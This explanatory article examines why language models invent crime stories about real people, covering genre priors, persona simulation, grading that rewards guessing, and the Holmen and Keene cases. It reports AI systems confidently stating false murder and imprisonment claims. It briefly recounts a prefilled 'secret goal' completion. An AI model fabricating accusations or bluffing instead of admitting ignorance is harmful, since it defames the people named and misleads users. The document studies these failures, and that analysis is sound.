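# Story conventions and false claims in AI-generated text about real people

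## What it means for a model to tell a story instead of reporting

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to ask about other people, such as a new colleague, a landlord or a local politician. Sometimes the reply is an invented biography with a plot, in which the person commits a crime, somebody suffers for it and a moral follows. In one such reply, ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, as the murderer of his own children. One proposed explanation is that the model has learned how stories usually go and completes its answer as a story. But a model could also produce a false accusation because it confused two people with the same name, misread a web page, or guessed, as it would with any question it couldn't answer.

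### How a model writes about a person

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text. Suppose a model is writing about Oda Brellvik, an invented dental technician in a small town. After "Oda Brellvik was born in", place names and years get high probabilities and most other words get low ones. If the software picks "Bergen", that word becomes part of the text the model continues, so a Norwegian school becomes more likely than a Swedish one in the next sentence, whether or not Bergen was right. Asked the same question again, the model may answer Tromsø.

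Developers build such a model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict how books, news articles, forum threads and other documents continue, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers use example conversations and graded answers to train the base model to respond to requests as an assistant.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates the first stage with a short passage that a base model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and David, who secretly wants the same job, gives her a lukewarm reference. Neither person exists, but that isn't a defect in a base model, because its task is to produce a likely continuation and office rivalry is a likely one.

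A model's information about a person comes from its training or from its prompt, the text it receives at the time of use. Training adjusts the numbers in the model, called weights. The model can't look up pages in its weights, and they reflect nothing written after the training data ends. Marie Curie appears in so many documents that a model will give her birthplace under almost any wording of the question. A dental technician may appear in none, or once, on a clinic's staff page. Web search works through the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. When the system runs a search, it adds text from the pages it finds to the prompt, and the model continues from there. This helps only if the pages are about the right Oda Brellvik and the continuation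 stays close to them.

"Know" is a vague word when applied to a program, and researchers usually define it in a way they can test. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), for example, sorts entities into known and unknown by asking the model about their attributes and counting the correct answers.

This process doesn't require a sentence to be based on a fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. A model can learn spelling and matching brackets because they follow patterns, but a pet's birthday follows none. A sentence about Brellvik's birthday can therefore have perfect grammar and a correctly formatted date and still be wrong, because 364 incorrect dates fit the sentence as well as the correct one.

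A model does not have to invent something, because it can also answer that it does not know. Writing one token at a time is not in itself the cause of the errors either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's explanation, points out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. It traces the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language. This is a statistical argument about false statements in general and does not treat stories as a special case.

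### Grounding, confabulation and genre priors

A statement is grounded when it depends on a fact the model has learned or on a source in its prompt. A grounded statement can still be false if it relies on a mistaken web page, and a model can guess a person's birthday correctly without any grounding.

Confabulation is invented detail presented as fact. Many papers call it hallucination, and they disagree about what that covers. Kalai and colleagues use the term for plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative definition, output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The word confabulation comes from medicine, where it describes patients who produce false memories without intending to deceive. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, note that some writers prefer it to hallucination because it does not suggest that a program has sensory experiences. They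 define confabulation as a "latent narrative impulse" to arrange whatever information is at hand into a consistent story. That is an interesting hypothesis but an awkward definition, because it assumes that invented answers are story-like. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, limit the word to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In the broad sense, a wrong birthday is a confabulation even though it contains no story.

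A genre prior is a model's learned expectation of what usually comes next in a kind of text. In an obituary, the surviving relatives come near the end. In a crime report, an arrest leads to a charge, and in a thriller, the friendly neighbour usually has something to hide. A model needs these expectations to write a passable obituary, but they can lead to false claims when they supply the content as well as the form. For example, a model with no information about how someone died may write "after a long illness" because an obituary is expected to give a cause of death and the phrase fits.

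Genre priors also apply to staff pages, which typically mention a degree, some years of experience and perhaps a dog. A model that invents a master's degree for Brellvik is following a genre prior, as is one that invents a murder. Evidence that models add details typical of a genre is therefore not enough to show that they tell stories. That would require story content where the request did not call for it.

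A request's frame is the form it takes, such as a question, a story, an obituary or a list of scandals. The notion is useful because an experimenter can change the frame and keep the subject the same. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* with pairs of prompts, one asking for a story about a teacher and the other for an explanation about one. Researchers can see the frame in the prompt, but they have to infer a genre prior from what the model writes under different frames.

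### Narrative is not fiction

Many scholars of narrative now treat it as a matter of degree, though they once treated it as a yes-or-no property. They call the extent to which a text reads as a story its narrativity. Liu and colleagues measure this by averaging scores from 1 to 5 for agency, event sequencing and world building. The agency score measures how prominently the text features people who experience and respond to events, event sequencing how clearly it orders those events in time, and world building how vividly it portrays the place where they happen. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) splits the same three elements into eleven finer ones, including conflict, a character's change of state, and causal links between events. Sui and colleagues instead use the probability that a trained classifier assigns to a text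 being a story, so their scores run from 0 to 1 and do not translate directly to the five-point scale.

A text can score high on any of these scales and still be entirely true. A true crime report has a culprit, a victim, a setting and a sequence of events, and if the reporter did the work properly, every sentence has a source. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) places a chronological news report below a novel with rich characters, but this ranking is based on plot and character, not accuracy. False statements that are hardly narratives are just as common. For example, "Oda Brellvik holds a diploma in dental technology and has worked at the clinic since 2011" may be false from beginning to end.

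Jean-Marie Schaeffer's handbook article *Fictional vs. Factual Narration* treats narrative and fiction as overlapping but distinct categories, and distinguishes both from error. On what he describes as the pragmatic account, a factual narrative makes a claim to truth and a fictional one does not. Mistakes and lies also make that claim, so they are false but not fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives the example of a physics textbook, which does not become fiction just because it contains errors.

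A harder case in the same entry is "Jimmy's World", a 1980 *Washington Post* article in which the journalist Janet Cooke presented largely made-up material as fact. The philosopher Harry Deutsch, who defines fiction by the author's act of making things up, counts it as fiction in disguise. Philosophers who look at what the author asserts can classify it as false non-fiction. A model's invented answer raises the same problem, with the added difficulty that it is doubtful whether a program asserts anything. But someone who asks a chatbot who Oda Brellvik is wants information and will read the reply as information. For practical purposes, the invented life story is therefore a false factual narrative, even if it resembles a short story.

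Readers cannot rely on the prose to tell whether a model is telling a story or reporting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no feature of style or syntax seems to distinguish fiction from non-fiction. Even free indirect discourse, a novelist's technique for presenting a character's thoughts in the third person, appears in journalism such as Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*.

### The conventions at issue

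Narrativity is too general to identify the harmful answers. An account of a day's hike scores well on agency, events and setting but contains no accusations. The invented biographies that cause concern draw on a smaller set of conventions, which made-up sentences about Brellvik can illustrate.

- A twist, in which a hidden truth overturns the first impression: "Neighbours thought of Brellvik as the quiet woman at number 12, until the police opened her cellar."
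- A villain, with a motive and usually a temperament: "Brellvik planned the fraud for two years and showed no remorse in court."
- A victim, whose suffering gives the events their weight: "Among those who lost their savings was a widow of 81 who had trusted Brellvik like a daughter."
- A fall and redemption: "Gambling cost Brellvik her marriage and her house, but today she counsels young addicts."
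- A closing lesson: "The case reminded a small town how easily trust turns into blindness."

Tzvetan Todorov, who coined the word narratology, held that stories share a structure of connected transformations. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) uses this idea to measure how narrative a text is, rating a text with all five of his types of stage above one with three or four. A fall and redemption is easy to recognise as a series of connected transformations, but the closing lesson is more a comment on the plot than part of it.

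Different story conventions give different evidence about where an answer came from. A villain in an answer about Brellvik might come from a real court case against another woman of the same name. If so, a search should find the case, with its dates and judge. A closing lesson is harmless in itself and contains almost nothing to look up, but a list of facts about a stranger doesn't need one. A lesson in reply to a plain question therefore suggests that the model is following the form of a moral tale or a feature article. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the model could have taken both the lesson and the namesake's case from a newspaper column. A story-shaped answer may also be true, since some real people have been swindlers who reformed.

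### Filling a gap and overriding a fact

The claim that models tell stories instead of reporting can mean two things. In gap-filling, the model confabulates when it has no relevant fact. In overriding, it gives a false answer even though it produces the right fact when asked another way.

Suppose that Oda Brellvik's name appears nowhere in a model's training data, and the model answers "Who is Oda Brellvik?" with the story of the fraud and the widow. This would be gap-filling. To show this, an investigator would ask for her employer, profession and year of birth in many different wordings and find that none produces the right answer. Invented details that change between attempts would also be evidence of gap-filling.

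Marie Curie died in 1934 in a sanatorium in the French Alps. Suppose a model says so when asked directly, but when asked for a true account of her last days in the style of a magazine profile, it writes that an explosion killed her at her laboratory bench. Together, the two answers would be evidence of overriding, because the model gave the correct fact in one frame and a false, more dramatic one in the other. The request has to be for a true account, since a user who asks for a novel about Curie has no reason to object to an invented death.

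*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general test of this kind. After a wrong answer, the investigator rephrases the question without adding hints (the paper recommends about ten versions) and may also vary the instructions and the settings that control how the model chooses tokens. If any version produces the right answer, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion, which corresponds roughly to overriding. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, the paper calls it a confabulation, a much narrower use of the word than the broad one. If the model never gets the answer right but answers under some wording that it doesn't know, the case goes into a separate category for expressed uncertainty. This last rule fits the present question awkwardly, because a model might answer a plain question with "I have no information about her" and then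 describe her as a swindler when asked for a magazine profile. That would still be gap-filling, and it would show the influence of the frame especially well.

The test is also biased, because further rephrasing can uncover a fact that earlier attempts missed but can never undo a correct answer. The number of apparent gaps is therefore an upper limit. Since one correct answer is enough, a model can also pass by luck when there are few possible answers. For example, a model that answers "no" whenever it is asked if someone has a criminal record will be right about Brellvik without having learned anything about her. Asking for her employer or year of birth is a better test. Hardly any document records that a dental technician has not committed fraud, so for most private people the model has no fact of innocence that a story could override.

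When a model overrides a fact it knows, a story pattern is only one possible cause. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that fails lacked the knowledge or had it and followed a stronger association. One of their examples describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the possible answers. A model may choose Einstein because his name and relativity occur together so often, so they ask it about the relevant facts separately to find out whether it lacked the knowledge. This kind of error can occur without a story. If the magazine profile had merely moved Curie's death to Paris, a strong association could also explain the error, since so much text about her mentions the city. The explosion is better evidence of a story pattern, and the evidence would be stronger if the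 explosion disappeared when the investigator asked for an encyclopedia entry of the same length.

The labels apply to single statements, and one answer can contain several kinds of statement. In a reply about Brellvik, a model might take her town from a clinic's website, take her conviction from someone else with the same name, and invent her remorse.

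## Why a text predictor might finish a factual question as a story

The question "Who is Oda Brellvik?" could come before many kinds of text, including a staff profile, an obituary and a newspaper report on a trial. A model with no facts about her still has to continue the text. In theory, it might produce a story because it falls back on the usual patterns of such texts, and some of them are stories about crimes.

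### A mixture of genres

The argument has a simple mathematical form:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ_g P(g | prompt) × P(continuation | g, name)

Here g is a genre, and Σ_g means a sum over all genres. The genre term, P(g | prompt), is the probability that a text beginning with this prompt belongs to genre g. The content term, P(continuation | g, name), is the probability of a particular continuation in a text of that genre about a person with that name.

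When a person is famous, what a model has learned about them mostly determines what it claims. It will probably say Marie Curie was born in Warsaw whichever genre it follows. The name Oda Brellvik suggests a Norwegian woman and little else, so what a model claims about her depends almost entirely on the genre.

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* describes a fairy-tale generator that the linguist Joseph E. Grimes wrote around 1960. The program picked some of the 31 plot functions in Vladimir Propp's study of folktales, such as the hero leaving home, put them in their proper order and filled prepared templates with actions. It had no facts about the hero, so none could affect the plot. A language model contains no such list of templates, but when a prompt gives it an unknown name, it similarly has little or no information about the person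 to constrain the story.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the question about Brellvik a model gives a staff page a probability of 0.60, an obituary 0.20, a crime report 0.05 and everything else 0.15. Suppose the text then opens with "Oda Brellvik gained attention due to a tragic event". Crime reports often begin like this, but staff pages almost never do. By Bayes' rule, a genre's probability after this opening is its earlier probability times the chance that a text in that genre opens this way, divided by the sum of these products across all genres.

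| Genre | Probability before | Chance of the opening | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff page | 60% | 0.0005 | 0.00030 | 2% |
| Obituary | 20% | 0.02 | 0.00400 | 27% |
| Other | 15% | 0.005 | 0.00075 | 5% |
| Crime report | 5% | 0.2 | 0.01000 | 66% |

Adding the products gives the opening a probability of only about 1.5%. But once the software has picked it, the probability that the text is a crime report rises from 5% to about 66%. Suppose the next sentence is "Police arrested her the same evening", which has a probability of 0.1 in a crime report, 0.001 in an obituary, 0.004 in other texts and zero on a staff page. The probability of a crime report then rises above 99%. A model that predicts well will go on to supply a motive and a verdict, because crime reports contain them.

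Over many attempts, crime reports would still make up 5% of all answers, not two thirds, because the tragic opening is rare and a harmless opening makes a crime report less likely. The mixture therefore explains why an invented crime comes with a complete plot. If invented crimes are common, the cause must be a high genre term for crime reports. The result also depends on how the software picks words. If it always picked the most probable one, Brellvik would probably get a staff page every time.

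The mixture is also a weaker claim than Sui and colleagues' "narrative impulse", which would push a model towards a coherent story whenever details are missing. Under the mixture, with the numbers above, a model would invent a dull staff page twelve times as often as a crime.

The formula is true by the law of total probability, and it would still be true if texts were divided by length or author instead of genre. But the claim that a trained model behaves as if it inferred a genre and kept to it could be false. Xie, Liang and colleagues developed a theory of this kind in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assume that a hidden "concept" governs each document. In a Wikipedia biography, for example, it makes the text move from name to nationality to occupation. A model averages over the possible concepts and gives more weight to those that fit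 the prompt. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept comes to dominate as the prompt includes more examples of it, provided it is distinct enough from the others. Small models that they trained on artificial text behaved this way, and the behaviour depended on the hidden concepts in the data.

However, the proof covers documents generated by a hidden Markov model, a simple kind of random process, and real training text is much messier. It also concerns prompts with several worked examples. "Who is Oda Brellvik?" has none, so the theory gives no reason to expect one genre to dominate before the answer begins. *R²A* (2026) uses the same mathematical form for personas, the characters or speakers a model can imitate. Its formula describes only the model's behaviour and does not require the model to have separate parts for selecting a persona and writing in its voice.

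### Authors and characters

A model can use a text's author, as well as its genre, to predict what comes next. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believed one set of statements, type B believed another, and type O believed both sets, including any contradictions between them. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles without labelling their authors. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with type A, 33% with type B and 36% only with type O. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type A, it produced type A statements 89% of the time. A network trained on a self-contradictory encyclopedia can therefore still write mostly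 consistent articles.

Andreas also describes how one word can steer the rest of a text. A model continuing "The best evidence that rutabagas are" might randomly pick "sentient" as the next word. Hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, but a plausible continuation now has to sound as if it were written by someone who does. The phrase "tragic event" in the answer about Brellvik has the same effect, because a writer who mentions a tragic event normally goes on to describe it. Models do not always stay consistent with what they have already written. In one GPT-3 sample that Andreas quotes, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that she always made it for them when they were a child.

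Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a part set by the prompt and the conversation so far. The novels, screenplays, biographies and newspaper articles in the training text supply stock characters and plots. In a more careful description, they call the model a simulator that keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the text grows, because they consider the comparison to an actor who has studied a role in advance misleading.

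They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object keeps it in mind throughout the game, but a chatbot only produces answers that agree with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the answers. Similarly, the tragic event in Brellvik's biography need not exist anywhere in the model when the opening appears. It might become a fire on one attempt and a stabbing on the next.

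Shanahan and colleagues derive a test from this. A chatbot's answers vary widely in meaning between attempts when it is making things up, but stay much the same when its weights contain incorrect information. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup would keep naming France, the 2018 winner, as champion. By this test, a namesake's real conviction should appear in answers about Brellvik with the same court and year each time, while the details of an invented one should change. The test is less useful for stock details such as "after a long illness", which could appear every time even if invented.

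Shanahan and colleagues discuss base models and leave open how well the picture fits after post-training. Marks and colleagues extend it to assistants. In their account, the model is like an author, and post-training refines one of its characters, the Assistant. As evidence they mention a case in which nobody had asked for fiction. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the products in person, as a human shopkeeper might offer to do, and added that it would be wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

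In another example, Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, stopping partway through a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal. The model completed the sentence with a familiar plot, but the researchers had written the incriminating half themselves, so the example is closer to a leading question than to a plain one.

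The idea that models simulate personas in general is still partly a hypothesis. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats it as one but gives a reason to expect it: speakers have fairly stable values and style, so inferring who is speaking makes a text easier to predict. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports more direct evidence. It found directions in the OLMo-3 model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. These directions were present within the first 0.22% of pre-training and remained largely effective for steering the model's behaviour after post-training. But the study covered only four traits, not genres. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and the summary on Anthropic's *persona selection model* page raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make future models less persona-like.

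The wording of a question can also help predict whether a model will answer it truthfully. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the internal state of Alpaca, an early assistant model, while it processed questions about common misconceptions. From the question alone, the classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%, better than guessing. Joshi and colleagues think it probably detected the style of the question or a false assumption in it. When they trained Alpaca on truthful answers, the share of unrelated questions it answered truthfully rose from 39% to 74%. This fits the idea that models can switch between more and less truthful kinds of speaker. However, the study deliberately covers only falsehoods that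 people had already put on the internet, not ones that models invent.

### Rewarded guessing

None of this explains why a model doesn't generate a statement that it has no information. The formula treats such a statement as one more kind of continuation. If it had a probability of 90% and the four genres shared the remaining 10% in the same proportions as before, the probability of a crime report would fall from 5% to 0.5%. If the tragic opening appeared anyway, the probability of a crime report would still rise to 66%.

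Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing lead models to admit uncertainty too rarely. Their analysis of pre-training shows that a base model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A model cannot tell which dates are valid for a birthday it never encountered.

Rarely mentioned facts are the hardest for this reason. A private person's birthday may appear only once in the training data, for example in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. An estimator by Alan Turing implies that if many items in a sample occur only once, many others have probably not occurred at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

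The precise bound, which holds with at least 99% probability in their simplified setting, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the corrections for E and N are about half a percentage point each, so a singleton rate of 20% gives a minimum error rate of about 19% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pre-training.

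This bound doesn't make false answers inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The two groups disagree largely over whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

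Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training largely because of how developers test them. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Any guess that might be right then scores higher on average than "I don't know", even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined grade this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. Guessing then raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because the old grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

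According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human graders often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so post-training on their preferences can reward a plausible fabrication more than an admission of ignorance.

Rewarded guessing explains why a model answers a question about a stranger at all, but not why the answer accuses that person of a crime. The guess most likely to score points is an ordinary job and no criminal record. Explaining a false murder accusation also requires a genre prior or one of the rival explanations.

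### Rival explanations

When a model seems to invent a crime, it may be describing a real one committed by someone else with the same name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average, and showed how models can write biographies in which each claim is true but the claims are about different people. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) found that models tend to favour one reading of an ambiguous name and do worse on the others. When asked directly, they often failed to mention that a name had another meaning, even though they had information about it. A private person is in a worse position than anyone in these experiments, because the training text may mention only their namesake. If the only Oda Brellvik in that text is a convicted fraudster, a model has no one else to connect the name to.

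A name can also pick up an association even if nobody else shares it. Suppose Brellvik had been a court reporter whose name appeared above hundreds of articles about fraud and assault. A model might have learned a strong link between her name and those crimes and a weaker one between her name and journalism. If it followed the stronger link, as a model may with Einstein and relativity, the failure would differ from the mixture's because the name does contribute information, but the model misuses it.

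A system with web search might find a correct article and misread it. If the article said that Brellvik testified at a murder trial because she had made the victim's dentures, the model might write that she was the defendant. Kalai and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world, as a wrong birthday given without a source would. A model can make an intrinsic error without following a story pattern, though such a pattern could lead it to cast a witness as the villain.

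Sometimes the user supplies the accusation. Kim and colleagues cite a classic psychology question that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. "Why did Oda Brellvik go to prison?" slips in a false premise in the same way, and it makes a crime report far more likely in the mixture before the model has written a word. Post-training could make this worse, because *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. But this explanation cannot account for a model that invents a crime in reply to a plain "Who is Oda Brellvik?".

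The remaining possible explanation is newsworthiness. Newspapers seldom print a private person's full name unless something has happened, often something bad. Suppose the newspaper in a town of 10,000 people names 50 private residents in a year, 20 of them in reports of crimes and accidents. Those 20 people are 40% of the residents named but only 0.2% of the town. A model trained only on this newspaper would predict bad news after an unfamiliar name 40% of the time, which is far too often for the town as a whole. Staff pages, sports results and lists of graduates reduce the effect in real training text, and this hypothetical example does not measure its actual size.

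A model could learn to expect newsworthy events in a given genre entirely from true reports. This explanation conflicts only with the idea that the pattern comes from fiction. The plot alone will often not show which explanation is right, because true crime reports are also stories.

### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the name, the frame or the source available to the model, one at a time. The predictions in the table assume a single cause. If an answer mixes a namesake's conviction with invented details, changing the name would remove the conviction but might not stop the model from inventing details.

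| Explanation | Changing the name | Changing the frame | Changing the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre prior from fiction | Other unknown names get the same kinds of plot | A request for a plain list of jobs and dates removes most of the plot | An accurate page about the person displaces the plot |
| Genre prior from news (newsworthiness) | Unknown full names attract crimes, especially with an age and home town attached | A news frame brings more crimes than a staff-directory frame | An accurate page about the person displaces the crime |
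| Rewarded guessing | Errors increase as names get rarer in the training text | A stated penalty for mistakes brings more admissions of ignorance | A useful page reduces errors, but guessing continues after a failed search |
| Confused names | The crime disappears with a name that nobody else has | The same crime returns with the same dates and places | A page that tells the two people apart corrects the answer |
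| Words that often occur together | The crime disappears with a name that has no such associations | The crime may persist, but some wordings bring out the right fact | A page that states the person's real role weakens the association |
| Misread source | The error remains if the new name also replaces the old one in the page | The error mostly remains while the page stays the same | Removing the page removes the accusation |
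| False premise from the user | The accusation attaches to any unknown name in the question | A neutral question removes the accusation | A page that contradicts the premise makes a correction more likely |

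## False life stories about named people

Complaints, lawsuits and news articles document some of the false life stories that AI systems have written about real people. The most useful of these sources include the question as well as the answer, because an invented crime is more surprising after "Who is he?" than after "Whom did he assault?" Some of the accounts come from lawsuits that no court has decided, so they remain allegations.

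### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In August 2024, Holmen asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" He comes from Trondheim, has three sons and isn't a public figure. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. ChatGPT did not yet look people up on the web; OpenAI added that feature later, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The Vienna-based data protection organisation noyb (2025) printed the full six-sentence reply in the complaint it filed for him with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority.

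The first sentence introduces Holmen as "a Norwegian individual who gained attention due to a tragic event". Short biographies usually give a profession here, and often a year of birth. This one has "individual" in place of a word like "carpenter" or "politician", which suggests that the model had little or no information about him. The rest of the sentence gives a reason to write about him.

In the second sentence, two of Holmen's young sons, aged 7 and 10, are found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. This sentence contains most of the details that someone could check. The home town is correct. The deaths are invented, but noyb calls the age gap between the boys "eerily similar" to the real one. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* goes further than the complaint and reports that the ages themselves were correct.

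In the third sentence, the father becomes the villain, convicted of murdering both boys and of attempting to murder a third son, who has not appeared until now. The story now has the correct number and sex of children, but it reaches three sons in an odd way, as two victims and a survivor. A model that had learned that Holmen has three sons might have been expected to mention all three at the start.

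According to the fourth sentence, the case shocked the local community and the nation, and the media covered it widely. This is a stock phrase in crime reporting, but it can be checked, because a murder that shocked Norway would have been reported in newspapers. The organisation searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name with a murder, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. A convicted namesake is therefore unlikely. The model could still have taken details from a real crime by a father with a different name, which a search for Holmen's name would not find.

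The fifth sentence gives the punishment as 21 years in prison, which it calls the maximum in Norway. Norwegian courts can sentence a murderer to at most 21 years, though they can also impose preventive detention and extend it. The invented punishment therefore depends on a fact about Norwegian law. If the story had been set in Texas, a life sentence or the death penalty would have been more likely.

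The last sentence states the story's lesson, that the incident "highlighted issues of mental health" and the complexities of family dynamics. The first five sentences don't mention anyone's mental health, and the lesson doesn't answer the question of who Holmen is. Of the six sentences, the last is the clearest sign that the model was completing a familiar kind of text.

The correct details are harder to explain. They could be luck, since about 4% of Norwegians live in Trondheim, a model that has to name a Norwegian town will tend to choose a large one, and about one in eight families with three children has only boys. But the details could also have come from Holmen. He had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and the BBC was told that these had produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". According to The Decoder, the earlier exchanges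 took place in the same chat. ChatGPT's memory function was reportedly off, but that only stops it from carrying over information from other chats. Earlier messages in the same chat are still part of the prompt. If Holmen had mentioned Trondheim or his sons earlier, the model could have reused that information, and a false crime story about his brother would have made another crime story more likely. Only a screenshot of the final answer is public, so outsiders can't check.

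It would also help to know whether ChatGPT repeats the same story when asked again, since by Shanahan and colleagues' test a stable story would suggest a fixed source in the weights. The Decoder reports that Holmen's representatives claim the false answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but they have not published evidence of this. The different stories that Holmen received on one day suggest instead that ChatGPT made up the details on the spot. The Decoder could not reproduce the accusation with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, but this is weak evidence because ChatGPT had begun to search the web by then. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) confirms that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it used web search, but nearly every explanation predicts that an accurate source would have this effect.

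The best explanation for the answer is that the model filled gaps by writing in the form of a crime report. The answer looks more like news than fiction because it has no twist or motive, and the shocked community, the media coverage and the "issues" that the incident highlighted are typical of newspapers. A thriller would have said more about the father. But the cause remains unknown, and the organisation itself calls the model a "black box".

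OpenAI answered Holmen's own complaint with a template reply. The complaint to Datatilsynet, filed on March 20, 2025, seeks a fine and an order that OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority by June 30, 2025. In November 2026, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending.

### Jimmy Keene

The American author James "Jimmy" Keene has a criminal past, but the suspected serial killer in his life story is another man, Larry Hall. In the 1990s Keene pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He then agreed to help the FBI by befriending Hall in prison and gathering evidence against him. In return, Keene was released after 17 months with his record cleared. His memoir became the Apple TV series "Black Bird", in which he is the protagonist.

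Keene sued Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates and displays with its search results. In Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh quotes the court's account of the allegations. Between May 24 and June 27, 2025, at least four Overviews allegedly contained false statements about Keene. Three followed a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth", and the fourth followed "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". Neither search asks about a crime. Set beside the two men's records, the statements look like this:

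| Alleged statement about Keene | Keene's record | Hall's record |
|---|---|---|
| Serving life without parole for multiple convictions | A ten-year drug sentence, of which he served 17 months | Serving life for kidnapping |
| Serving life without parole for the murders of three women | No murder conviction | Suspected of dozens of murders, convicted of none |
| Convicted of drug trafficking | Pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy; conviction later expunged | Not the source of this claim |
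| Serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Not in prison | Serving his sentence in Butner |

The last row is the best evidence that the system confused the two men. The United States has more than a hundred federal prisons, and a general expectation about murderers would not explain why the system named the one where Hall is held. The three murdered women match Hall less closely. He was convicted of kidnapping, so the system either turned a suspicion into a conviction or invented the number. A genre prior could have supplied the murder conviction, since the killer in serial killer stories usually goes to prison for murder.

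Keene's case could be described as both a swap of hero and villain and a misread page, since misreading is one way to produce such a swap. According to the ruling, each Overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements. Any biography of Keene has to mention Hall, usually in sentences with two men and one "he", so a system that summarises such a page can easily attach the prison sentence to the wrong man. The system may also have drawn on a second page about Hall, where it could have found the name of the prison.

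The searches may have contributed because users were looking for information that the page did not provide. Keene has no widely reported net worth. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint alleges that one Overview explained this by describing him as a criminal rather than a famous person whose wealth is public knowledge. The system seems to have lacked an answer and given a false account of who Keene is instead. Similarly, the claim of a life sentence in Butner implies a "yes" to the question of whether he is still alive.

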